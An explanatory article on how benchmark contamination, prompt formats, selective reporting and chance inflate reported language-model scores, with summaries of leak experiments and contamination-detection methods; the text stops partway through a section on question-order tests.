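# Benchmark contamination and the robustness of reported language-model gains

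## What does a benchmark score measure, and why might a reported gain not be real?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use benchmarks to compare models, and researchers use them to judge whether a new training method works better than an old one. The score, usually a percentage, measures only how often a model answered a particular list of questions correctly, under one set of instructions and one way of marking. Readers mostly want to know something broader, such as how good the model is at mathematics or programming, and a score can mislead them about that in several ways.

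Suppose a paper describes a new training method and reports that it lifts a model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, from 78% to 80%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gain comes to about 26 extra correct answers. Any of the following could have produced it, alone or together:

- The method made the model better at solving arithmetic problems.
- Some of the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the new training data. The usual name for this is contamination.
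- The new training data held many problems made to resemble GSM8K, though none from the test itself. This is benchmark-targeted training.
- The researchers changed the prompt (the text that surrounds each question) or the program that marks the answers.
- They ran the new method several times and reported the best run.
- Chance: on another 1,319 problems of the same sort, the gain might have vanished.

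Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) and produces a base model. In the second stage, called post-training, they use further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions and reason through problems. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and so does sampling answers from the finished model. A number called the seed determines those choices, so the same training recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score.

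Test questions should not appear in the training data, which the model learns from, so researchers hold out separate test data and use it only for measurement. This separation is not quite enough, because researchers can still fit their decisions to a test. If a team checks one benchmark after every design choice and keeps whatever raises the score, it ends up with a recipe that suits that benchmark. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore evaluates a small open base model on two lists of benchmarks, a development list that includes the knowledge test MMLU and a held-out list that includes GSM8K.

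### Four standard benchmarks

MMLU is the broadest of the four benchmarks that recur in this literature. It was introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) and consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). In the original scoring method, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model's choice is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for American graduate and medical examinations, so the material was on the web before MMLU existed.

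For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid writers to produce about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* estimates that fewer than 2% contain an error that breaks the problem. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Only the final answer, 6, is graded, so a model can reach it by faulty reasoning and still be marked correct.

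MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is 7). The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer after standardizing the notation, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. On a sample of 20 problems, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right, and a student who does not like mathematics got 8. Many papers now use only MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues).

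HumanEval tests programming with 164 short Python tasks. Each task describes what a function should do, and the model's code is run against hidden checks, 7.7 per task on average, all of which it must pass. One task asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the tasks by hand to avoid contamination, because their model had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already held solutions to many public programming problems.

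The same paper popularised a family of scores called pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n attempts per task, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With k = 1 the formula simplifies to c/n, so pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. The score depends heavily on k. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

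### Who still uses them

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on these tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by guesswork. On MATH, the models its creators tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and they calculated that, on the trend of the time, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. GPT-5 scores 99.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, according to Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*. The leading developers now advertise results on other tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generation, includes a table of recent releases in which the coding results come from longer tasks such as SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software,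 and HumanEval does not appear.

Smaller models still have plenty of room to improve on the older tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares five open base models of modest size, which score 62% to 74% on MMLU, 74% to 82% on GSM8K, 10% to 28% on MATH and 42% to 57% on HumanEval. Most of the newer tests are also unsuitable for base models because, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, a model without post-training needs benchmarks that do not require it to follow instructions. Papers on training methods, which usually work with small models to save money, also use the older tests heavily. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), on a faster way to train with mixed sources of text, uses MMLU, GSM8K, MATH-500 and HumanEval.

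Doubtful gains do the most damage when researchers use them to judge new training methods. We don't need GSM8K to know that a frontier model can do arithmetic, but a two-point gain on it may be the main evidence that a new method works. Very small models have the opposite problem to saturation, because their scores can be close to chance. OLMo 2 1B, the comparison model for OPEN-1B, scores 26.9% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so a gain or loss there may be only luck.

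### Prompts, marking and selection

The wording and layout of a test can change a score more than a new training method does. *Think Twice* (2026) gives MMLU results for several small base models in three formats. The first model in its table scores 52.5% in the default format, 54.8% with five solved examples in the prompt, and 42.7% in a "cloze" format, which typically ranks the full text of each option instead of its letter. A paper that took its baseline from one format and its new result from another could report a twelve-point gain even if the model had not improved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the ordinary sensitivity of MMLU to prompt changes at 4% to 5%, which is twice the gain in the GSM8K example.

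Test settings can also affect a score. *Beyond Data Schedule* limits each GSM8K or MATH answer to 256 tokens (word fragments), so a model that writes long explanations could run out of space before it reaches its final answer. The remedy is to test old and new models the same way. The paper's researchers did this by testing the older Qwen1.5 models with the same prompts, limits and scoring rules as their own. Readers of company announcements can rarely be sure that this was done. For example, every figure in the table of *Beyond Passing Tests* comes from the vendor's own testing software and settings.

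Selection is harder to see, because a paper usually shows only the results its authors kept. It need not be dishonest. Chen and colleagues openly reported GPT-Neo's best result from three temperatures (settings for how random the sampled answers are), which raised the score of a rival to their own model, Codex. But picking the best of several results inflates a score whoever benefits. If runs of one recipe scatter around their average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will on average land about 1.2 points above it. Comparing that best run with a single run of an equally good older method would therefore show an average gain of about 1.2 points, more than half of a reported two-point gain.

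### Chance and the standard error

Even a single, honest run contains luck, because the test is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, much larger pool, and asks how far the score on this draw would typically lie from the score on the whole pool. That typical distance is the standard error. When every answer is simply right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of n questions right, the estimate is

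standard error = √( p(1−p) / n )

For a score of 80% on GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.8% to 82.2%, and so includes the old score of 78%. This interval shows the scale of the noise, but testing whether the new method helped requires a separate calculation comparing the two models, which can be more precise when both answered the same questions. In the Mellum 2 comparison, four of the five models score between 80.1% and 82.0% on GSM8K, and I would not rank them on that evidence.

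The size of the test makes a large difference:

| Benchmark | Test items | One question is worth | Standard error at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.007 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (full test) | 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.6 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |

The formula captures only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. It doesn't account for variation between training runs of the same recipe, or for contamination. A model that had memorised every answer would score 100%, and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

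### Degrees of exposure

Many kinds of training data fall between a leaked test and honest practice. The clearest case is an exact duplicate, which repeats a test item word for word. A paraphrased duplicate has the same content in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define "semantic duplicates" broadly, counting any training item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, a test item from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, requires a function that flattens a nested list. They found a function in the public training data of the model Olmo 3 that does the same job with a different method and different variable names. A search for matching strings of words would miss this function, even though it gives away the solution.

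A model's score can also rise because it has practiced on the same kind of question, rather than on the test questions themselves. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. The model's GSM8K score rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. It is hard to call this cheating, since GSM8K comes with some 7,500 training problems of its own, and its makers expected people to use them. But a model that has had this practice will beat one that has not, and a reader may credit the difference to a better design.

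The mildest degree is practice with the task format alone, such as multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. A base model may have learned the right fact and still do badly because it has rarely been trained on prompts that call for a single letter. Similarity of topic alone seems to have little effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts most similar to a benchmark's items, excluding duplicates of those items, its scores did not improve.

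No single check catches all these degrees of exposure. Searching the training data for matching text finds exact duplicates, but none of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. Newly written questions can expose a model that has memorised particular items, whatever their wording, but a model trained on GSM8K-style problems will do just as well on new problems of that style. A different benchmark in the same subject can reveal such training, unless the model practised a format that both benchmarks share. Repeating the training with new seeds guards against lucky or selected runs, but it can't detect any degree of exposure because every run learns from the same data.

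An inflated score does not prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. Inflation is the part of a score that disappears on equally hard questions for which nothing could have prepared the model. If 80% becomes 75% on such questions, the model still solves three in four. Exposure does not always inflate a score either, because the model may have been able to solve the leaked item anyway. Nor does finding an item on the web establish that the model learned it, as Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) acknowledge in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, which searched for MMLU questions online. With MMLU, it is hard to separate legitimate learning from exposure to test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to measure knowledge that models pick up in training, which includes learning from textbooks, and some textbooks print the practice questions at the end of the chapter.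 Competition mathematics offers a clearer case. Exposure may have inflated today's MATH scores, but Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points on the new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard, according to Stanford HAI.

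## How does test material get into training data, and how much does it raise scores?

Most contamination is probably accidental. Developers collect text for base models by copying much of the public web, and benchmarks are on the web because their creators want other people to use them. The files sit in code repositories, in papers and on dataset pages. *The benchmark leak* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes some of the ways they spread. A researcher publishes a notebook containing the test set so that others can rerun an experiment, and other people repost it. Forum users quote a question to dispute its official answer, so both appear in the same post. Companies print sample questions with their answers in the reports for new models.

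Some benchmark creators put a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude any document containing it. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, has one. But according to tianpan.co, most software that removes duplicates from training data does not look for these strings. A benchmark question quoted on a forum would also appear without the string.

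Coding benchmarks built from real software are also vulnerable because the software is public. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found that some of the underlying projects had spread widely through copies, student coursework and generated datasets, while others looked much cleaner. This shows only that a model developer could have collected the answers. The evidence is more direct for the related SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog.

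Post-training data can be contaminated too. Fine-tuning needs questions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check. A benchmark supplies both, so its items easily end up in a collection drawn from many sources. Developers also use strong models to write training material for other models. A model that has memorised a test may reproduce its questions when asked for practice problems, even if nobody involved opened the test file. Many developers now rewrite existing text in large quantities, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out. This can turn one leaked item into many paraphrases.

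Agents with network access may also find published answers while taking a test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from contamination of the training data.

### The CursorBench leak

In July 2026, the precaution of keeping a test private failed for Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), its engineers record real questions they have asked a model, and the code they then submitted serves as the answer. Because the tasks come from the company's internal code, other developers are unlikely to pick them up from the web.

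Cursor, however, also trains models. It built Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI and released it on July 8 (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026). In a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. It said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the benchmark out of the launch comparison and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models.

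A snapshot of the code could contain the changes that count as correct answers. Cursor did not say how many tasks this affected, and outsiders cannot count them because the test set is not public. Cursor has since added new, longer problems to the benchmark. Its leaderboard for version 4.0 includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

### How many copies does it take?

To measure how much a leak raises scores, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the leaked material and once without it. Nobody does this with a large commercial model, because of the cost, but researchers have done it with small ones.

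Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, mixed copies of the MATH test set into ordinary web text. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. The MATH test set, with its worked solutions, has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up around 2% of that model's training data.

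With up to 10 copies, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores reached the maximum. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, the entire gain disappeared. Every score the paper lists for these altered problems is 0.04% or lower, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals.

The models had therefore memorised the solutions and learned no usable mathematics from them. This may not hold for large models. A model with 344 million parameters can solve almost no MATH problems without having seen the solutions, so it has no mathematical skill for the leaked solutions to improve. A stronger model might learn something general from 5,000 worked solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not observe this.

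Small doses did leave a trace, though not in the scores. The researchers also measured each model's loss on the official solutions, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the loss at different amounts of training computation C:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The first term, E, is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. It fell from 3.59 with no copies of the test to 0.03 with 316. Even a single copy brought almost all the models below the estimated floor for clean data. If that estimate is right, one copy of the test lowers the loss more than unlimited extra computation would. But the estimate extends a curve far beyond the small models used to fit it, and a single copy did not visibly increase the number of correct answers.

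One reason is that a model must reproduce a long solution from memory without going astray. If it gives each correct next token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of getting through a solution of 100 tokens and only a 2% chance for 400 tokens. In practice a model tends to become surer as it goes along, because it has more of the memorised text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a loss at token t of E + A·t^(−α), where E, A and α now describe a single model. The chance of reproducing all T tokens is then approximately

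P(T) ≈ exp( −E·(T − 1) − A·(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) )

If E is above zero, a constant risk of error remains at every token, and the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the risk shrinks so fast that even a very long solution can contain no errors. Heavily contaminated models fell into this second case.

How often a model reproduces memorised answers also depends on the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Two laboratories using different temperatures could therefore find very different amounts of inflation in the same contaminated model. The marking program also introduced errors. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used one gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and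 they worked with its developers to correct it.

### Multiple choice and forgetting

Much smaller doses raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, combined questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data altogether and inserted others at random points, between 4 and 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicates, since a question in one benchmark sometimes gave away the answer to a question in another. The difference between the inserted questions and the withheld ones shows how much the exposure was worth. These are the results for models with Chinchilla-optimal amounts of training data:

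| Parameters | Withheld questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

In the multiple-choice experiment, four copies of the test material raised the 350-million-parameter model's score by 11 points. Ten copies of MATH barely raised the score of a model of nearly the same size, trained on nearly the same amount of text. Much of this difference is probably due to the type of test. The multiple-choice test only required a model to assign the right ending a higher probability than the wrong ones, so even slight memorization could change its answer. MATH required it to write out a solution and get the exact answer.

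A single copy has a smaller effect, though perhaps still some. In early experiments with one copy, Bordt and colleagues often saw differences of one or two points, too small to distinguish from chance. They estimate from the four-copy result that one copy could add up to three points under Chinchilla-optimal training. That would matter in a paper whose new method beats an old one by two points.

Most current models train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on over ten times the recommended amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question raised the score by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies made no detectable difference.

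To find out why, the researchers put all the contamination into one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. The advantage shrank steadily. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, it had vanished even for questions the model had seen 144 times. But the later text had to be new, because some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. Questions spread evenly through training also left a stronger effect than questions bunched near the end.

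Further training also erased most of the gain from contamination in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues added four benchmarks, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 points. After ordinary training for 13% of the remaining steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model was no longer measurably better than before the leak on two of the benchmarks, and was about two points better on the other two.

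Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The direct contribution of an early example shrinks along with the parameters. After many steps, the fraction left is

(1 − γ₁λ) · (1 − γ₂λ) · (1 − γ₃λ) · …

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. If each step removes 0.003%, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In tests on the smallest model, forgetting was always faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a cautious guide to models they could not afford to train. They estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. For Llama 3, then, the estimate offers no reassurance about a leak in the remaining 90%.

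### Reconciling the results

Leaked test material can apparently have a huge effect on scores or none. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Contamination Paradox* that the effect depends on the test material's share of the training data rather than on the number of copies. Models are trained to predict their data, so memorising the test improves their training performance more when the test makes up a larger share. The number of parameters also matters, because it limits how much a model can memorise.

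This fits the experiments in which the copies were spread throughout training. Increasing the training data from 2 to 15 times the Chinchilla amount, with the number of copies fixed at 12, cuts the copies' share of the data by a factor of 7.5. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar dilution with MATH. Extra fresh text made clean models better at predicting the test solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse at it.

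The effect of a leak also depends on its timing, not just its share of the training data. The four benchmarks inserted into OLMo-7B's training data were a minute part of a run of more than two trillion tokens, but they initially raised scores by 17 points because they appeared in a short stretch of training and the researchers tested the model immediately afterwards. A leak near the end of training likewise leaves little time for forgetting.

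Bordt and colleagues' results therefore don't show that contamination is harmless in modern models. They studied only exact duplicates in the training of base models with at most 7 billion parameters. Post-training uses much less data, so a leaked test can make up a far larger share of it, and because post-training comes last, little or no training on other text follows. However, further training can also weaken the effect of an earlier leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, clean and lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions. Models trained on more than 10 copies of the test got worse, apparently because they were losing the solutions they had memorised.

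### A controlled leak

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of a leak during fine-tuning differently, by inventing tasks that a model could not solve without inside information. For example, a task might call for a program that selects all orders above customer K7's registered limit, which could be 10, 20, 50 or 100. The correct limit appears only in a private record, so a model that has not seen the record can only guess. The model's choice goes into a ready-made program, which runs on hidden data to check the result.

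Singh created 2,048 of these tasks, half in SQL, the database language, and half in Python. For each language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a model's behaviour, on each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. One adapter was trained on the private records for half of the tasks, and the other on the records for the remaining half. Every task therefore has scores from both an exposed and an unexposed version of each model, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the result.

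The unexposed versions scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and language, and the 95% interval excluded zero in all four cases. The gains were almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and were 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the database or program but kept the same private answer.

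In the MATH experiments, by contrast, rewording the problems removed the entire benefit. Those models had memorised whole solutions, and they probably no longer recalled them when the wording changed. Singh's adapters had learned a short fact, linking a key to a value, that stayed useful however the question was worded. A reworded test can therefore detect memorised solutions but miss memorised facts of this kind.

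The experiment shows that a leak can raise scores, but its figures are a poor guide to how much leaks inflate real benchmark scores. Each training record appeared 32 times. Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence, by factors between 0.28 and 0.44, which presumably affected the size of the gain. Ordinary benchmark questions can be solved without leaked information, so a leak helps only with those the model would otherwise have got wrong. Singh did not repeat the training with different seeds, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

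### Paraphrased duplicates in Olmo 3

The experiments described so far used leaks researchers had planted. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for existing leaks, including paraphrased duplicates, in the public training data of Olmo 3. Their figures have changed between versions of the paper, and those given here are from the latest.

The researchers searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the base model's training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used a separate model to convert every passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model to check the pairs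 it flagged.

Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming competitions and are much harder. Duplicates are to be expected for MBPP because many of its tasks are standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that would probably appear in any large collection of code.

The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge with their own labels on 190 pairs and found that it missed 30% of one common type of CodeForces duplicate, in which one problem contains the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They regard their totals as lower bounds because of the missed duplicates and the small sample of base-model data. But a count of problems with "at least one" duplicate is very sensitive to false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of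 unrelated pairs will almost always flag at least one pair among a hundred. The second check should remove many of these errors. Counting only the single closest match for each problem, which is much less prone to them, gives 28%.

The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team, which reports a ZebraLogic score for the model, has since corrected the error. An earlier version of the paper gave the 70% figure for the whole benchmark.

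The leaked puzzles seem to have raised Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score only modestly. The model scored 18% after its first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third, which included the leaked puzzles. It still failed about two-thirds of the puzzles after training directly on half the answers. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the last rise of 4.5 points. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the second stage, and they found no ZebraLogic duplicates in that stage's data, so ordinary improvement could also account for some of the last rise.

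### Gains on items the model has not seen

The researchers next tested how duplicates affect a model. They used three benchmarks: ZebraLogic, MBPP, and a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning test. They divided each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. Each time, they also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any gain carried over. The table gives the range of results where they tried several kinds of paraphrase.

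| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Seen half, after exact duplicates | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| Unseen half, after exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Unseen half, after paraphrased duplicates | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Related benchmark | TrueDetective | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
| Its score before fine-tuning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
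| Its score after paraphrased duplicates | 28.3–29.8% | 49.3–50.7% | 67.0% |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had seen, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain. The training answers included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo 3 probably learned from that reasoning how to work through this kind of puzzle. It would presumably show the same gain on newly written MuSR mysteries.

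Results differed on the other benchmarks. Training on exact duplicates of MBPP tasks raised scores mainly on those tasks, while training on paraphrases also raised scores on the unseen half. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles did not raise the score on unseen puzzles, and one kind of paraphrase lowered it by more than eight points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

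Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR is their best example, but the evidence that its gain stayed within the benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective both before and after, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, has little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval most closely resembles the benchmark it was paired with, and its score did rise by almost 12 points.

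These experiments used high concentrations of test material. To test a more realistic level, the researchers estimated from their search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They then fine-tuned three base models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 paraphrased MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat clean ones by 13 to 17 points on items with duplicates and by 10 to 11 points on items without them. The abstract of an earlier version gave 13 to 19 points for the items without duplicates.

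For Olmo 3, the 11-point advantage on unseen items was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). It was absent after five passes, and more than half of it came from the clean model's score falling between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, showed the effect earlier and more clearly.

The experiment's level of duplication is also less realistic than it sounds. Four duplicates per item is a small number, but duplicating 125 items filled 5% of the training data with a single type of puzzle. The rate came from MBPP, whose simple tasks are unusually easy to duplicate by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the experiment shows what MBPP's level of duplication might do to scores on a different benchmark. It is still unknown how much the existing duplicates raised Olmo 3's own scores on MBPP and CodeForces.

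## Can anyone tell whether a model was trained on the test?

People can sometimes tell, depending on how much access they have. Developers can search their own training data for test questions. Outsiders usually can't, because companies that publish a model rarely publish its training data. If outsiders can run the model themselves, they can at least read the probabilities it assigns to any text. With a commercial chatbot, they may have only its answers.

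### Searching the training data

The usual search takes every overlapping sequence of a fixed length, say eight words, in a test question and counts how many also occur in the training data. A 30-word question has 23 such sequences. If the rule flags any question with more than 30% of its sequences in the data, seven matches are enough.

Exact matching with short windows of words flags stock phrases such as "which of the following", while long windows miss copies with small edits. With eight-word windows, changing one word breaks up to eight of them. Changing the 8th, 16th and 24th words of a 30-word question breaks all 23, so a copy that keeps nine-tenths of the wording can show no overlap. A paraphrase goes undetected for the same reason. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, list other material that exact matching may miss, including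 fragments of solutions, online discussions and practice problems written by other models.

The search can also raise false alarms. SQuAD, a reading benchmark, contains passages from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia will appear contaminated even if it has never seen the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give this as a reason to distrust the method.

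Reddy M and Karmakar tried to reduce false alarms by also requiring the correct answer to appear. They had no access to training data, so they searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and examined the excerpts from the top five results. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, using eight-word windows and a 30% threshold. They estimate that this exposure adds about four points of accuracy, which they calculated by multiplying the models' reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4. This estimate does not measure how much better the models did on the flagged questions.

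Embedding search, which Spiesberger and colleagues used on Olmo 3's training data, can find paraphrases. But two different problems about trains can have embeddings as similar as those of two versions of the same problem, so a person or another model still has to judge each pair and will make some mistakes.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A checker without access to the training data can test whether the model assigns a text suspiciously high probability, which researchers call membership inference. The simplest version measures the loss on the whole text, but ordinary sentences are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. *Min-K% Prob (Detecting Pretraining Data)* instead averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least likely tokens. This average tends to be higher for memorised text.

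Suppose a ten-token sentence contains one rare surname. A model that has never seen the sentence might give the surname a probability of 1 in 10,000, while a model that has memorised it might give 1 in 10. With K set to 10, the score depends on that token alone, and is −9.2 for the first model and −2.3 for the second. But a model that has never seen the sentence might also give the surname a high probability if it learned the relevant facts from other text, so no single cutoff can reliably identify memorisation.

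Researchers test these detectors on models whose training data they know. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Judging a whole dataset is easier than judging a single question, because weak evidence from many questions can be combined. CoDeC, the method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), measures how a model's confidence changes when other items from the same dataset come first in the prompt. It separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. But training on related or synthetic data also affects its results, so a positive result could come from benchmark-targeted training as well as from a leaked test.

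Canary strings allow a cleaner test. Since the string is random, there is no reason for a model to assign it a higher probability than other random strings of the same form unless it was in the training data. The checker can generate thousands of alternatives and rank the real string among them by probability. A high rank shows that the model was trained on the string, though it may have come from a page that contained none of the questions. The test also can't detect copies of the benchmark that lacked the string.

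### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues found a similar test for benchmarks that have no canary string. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

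In the basic version, the checker computes the model's log-probability for the whole list in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

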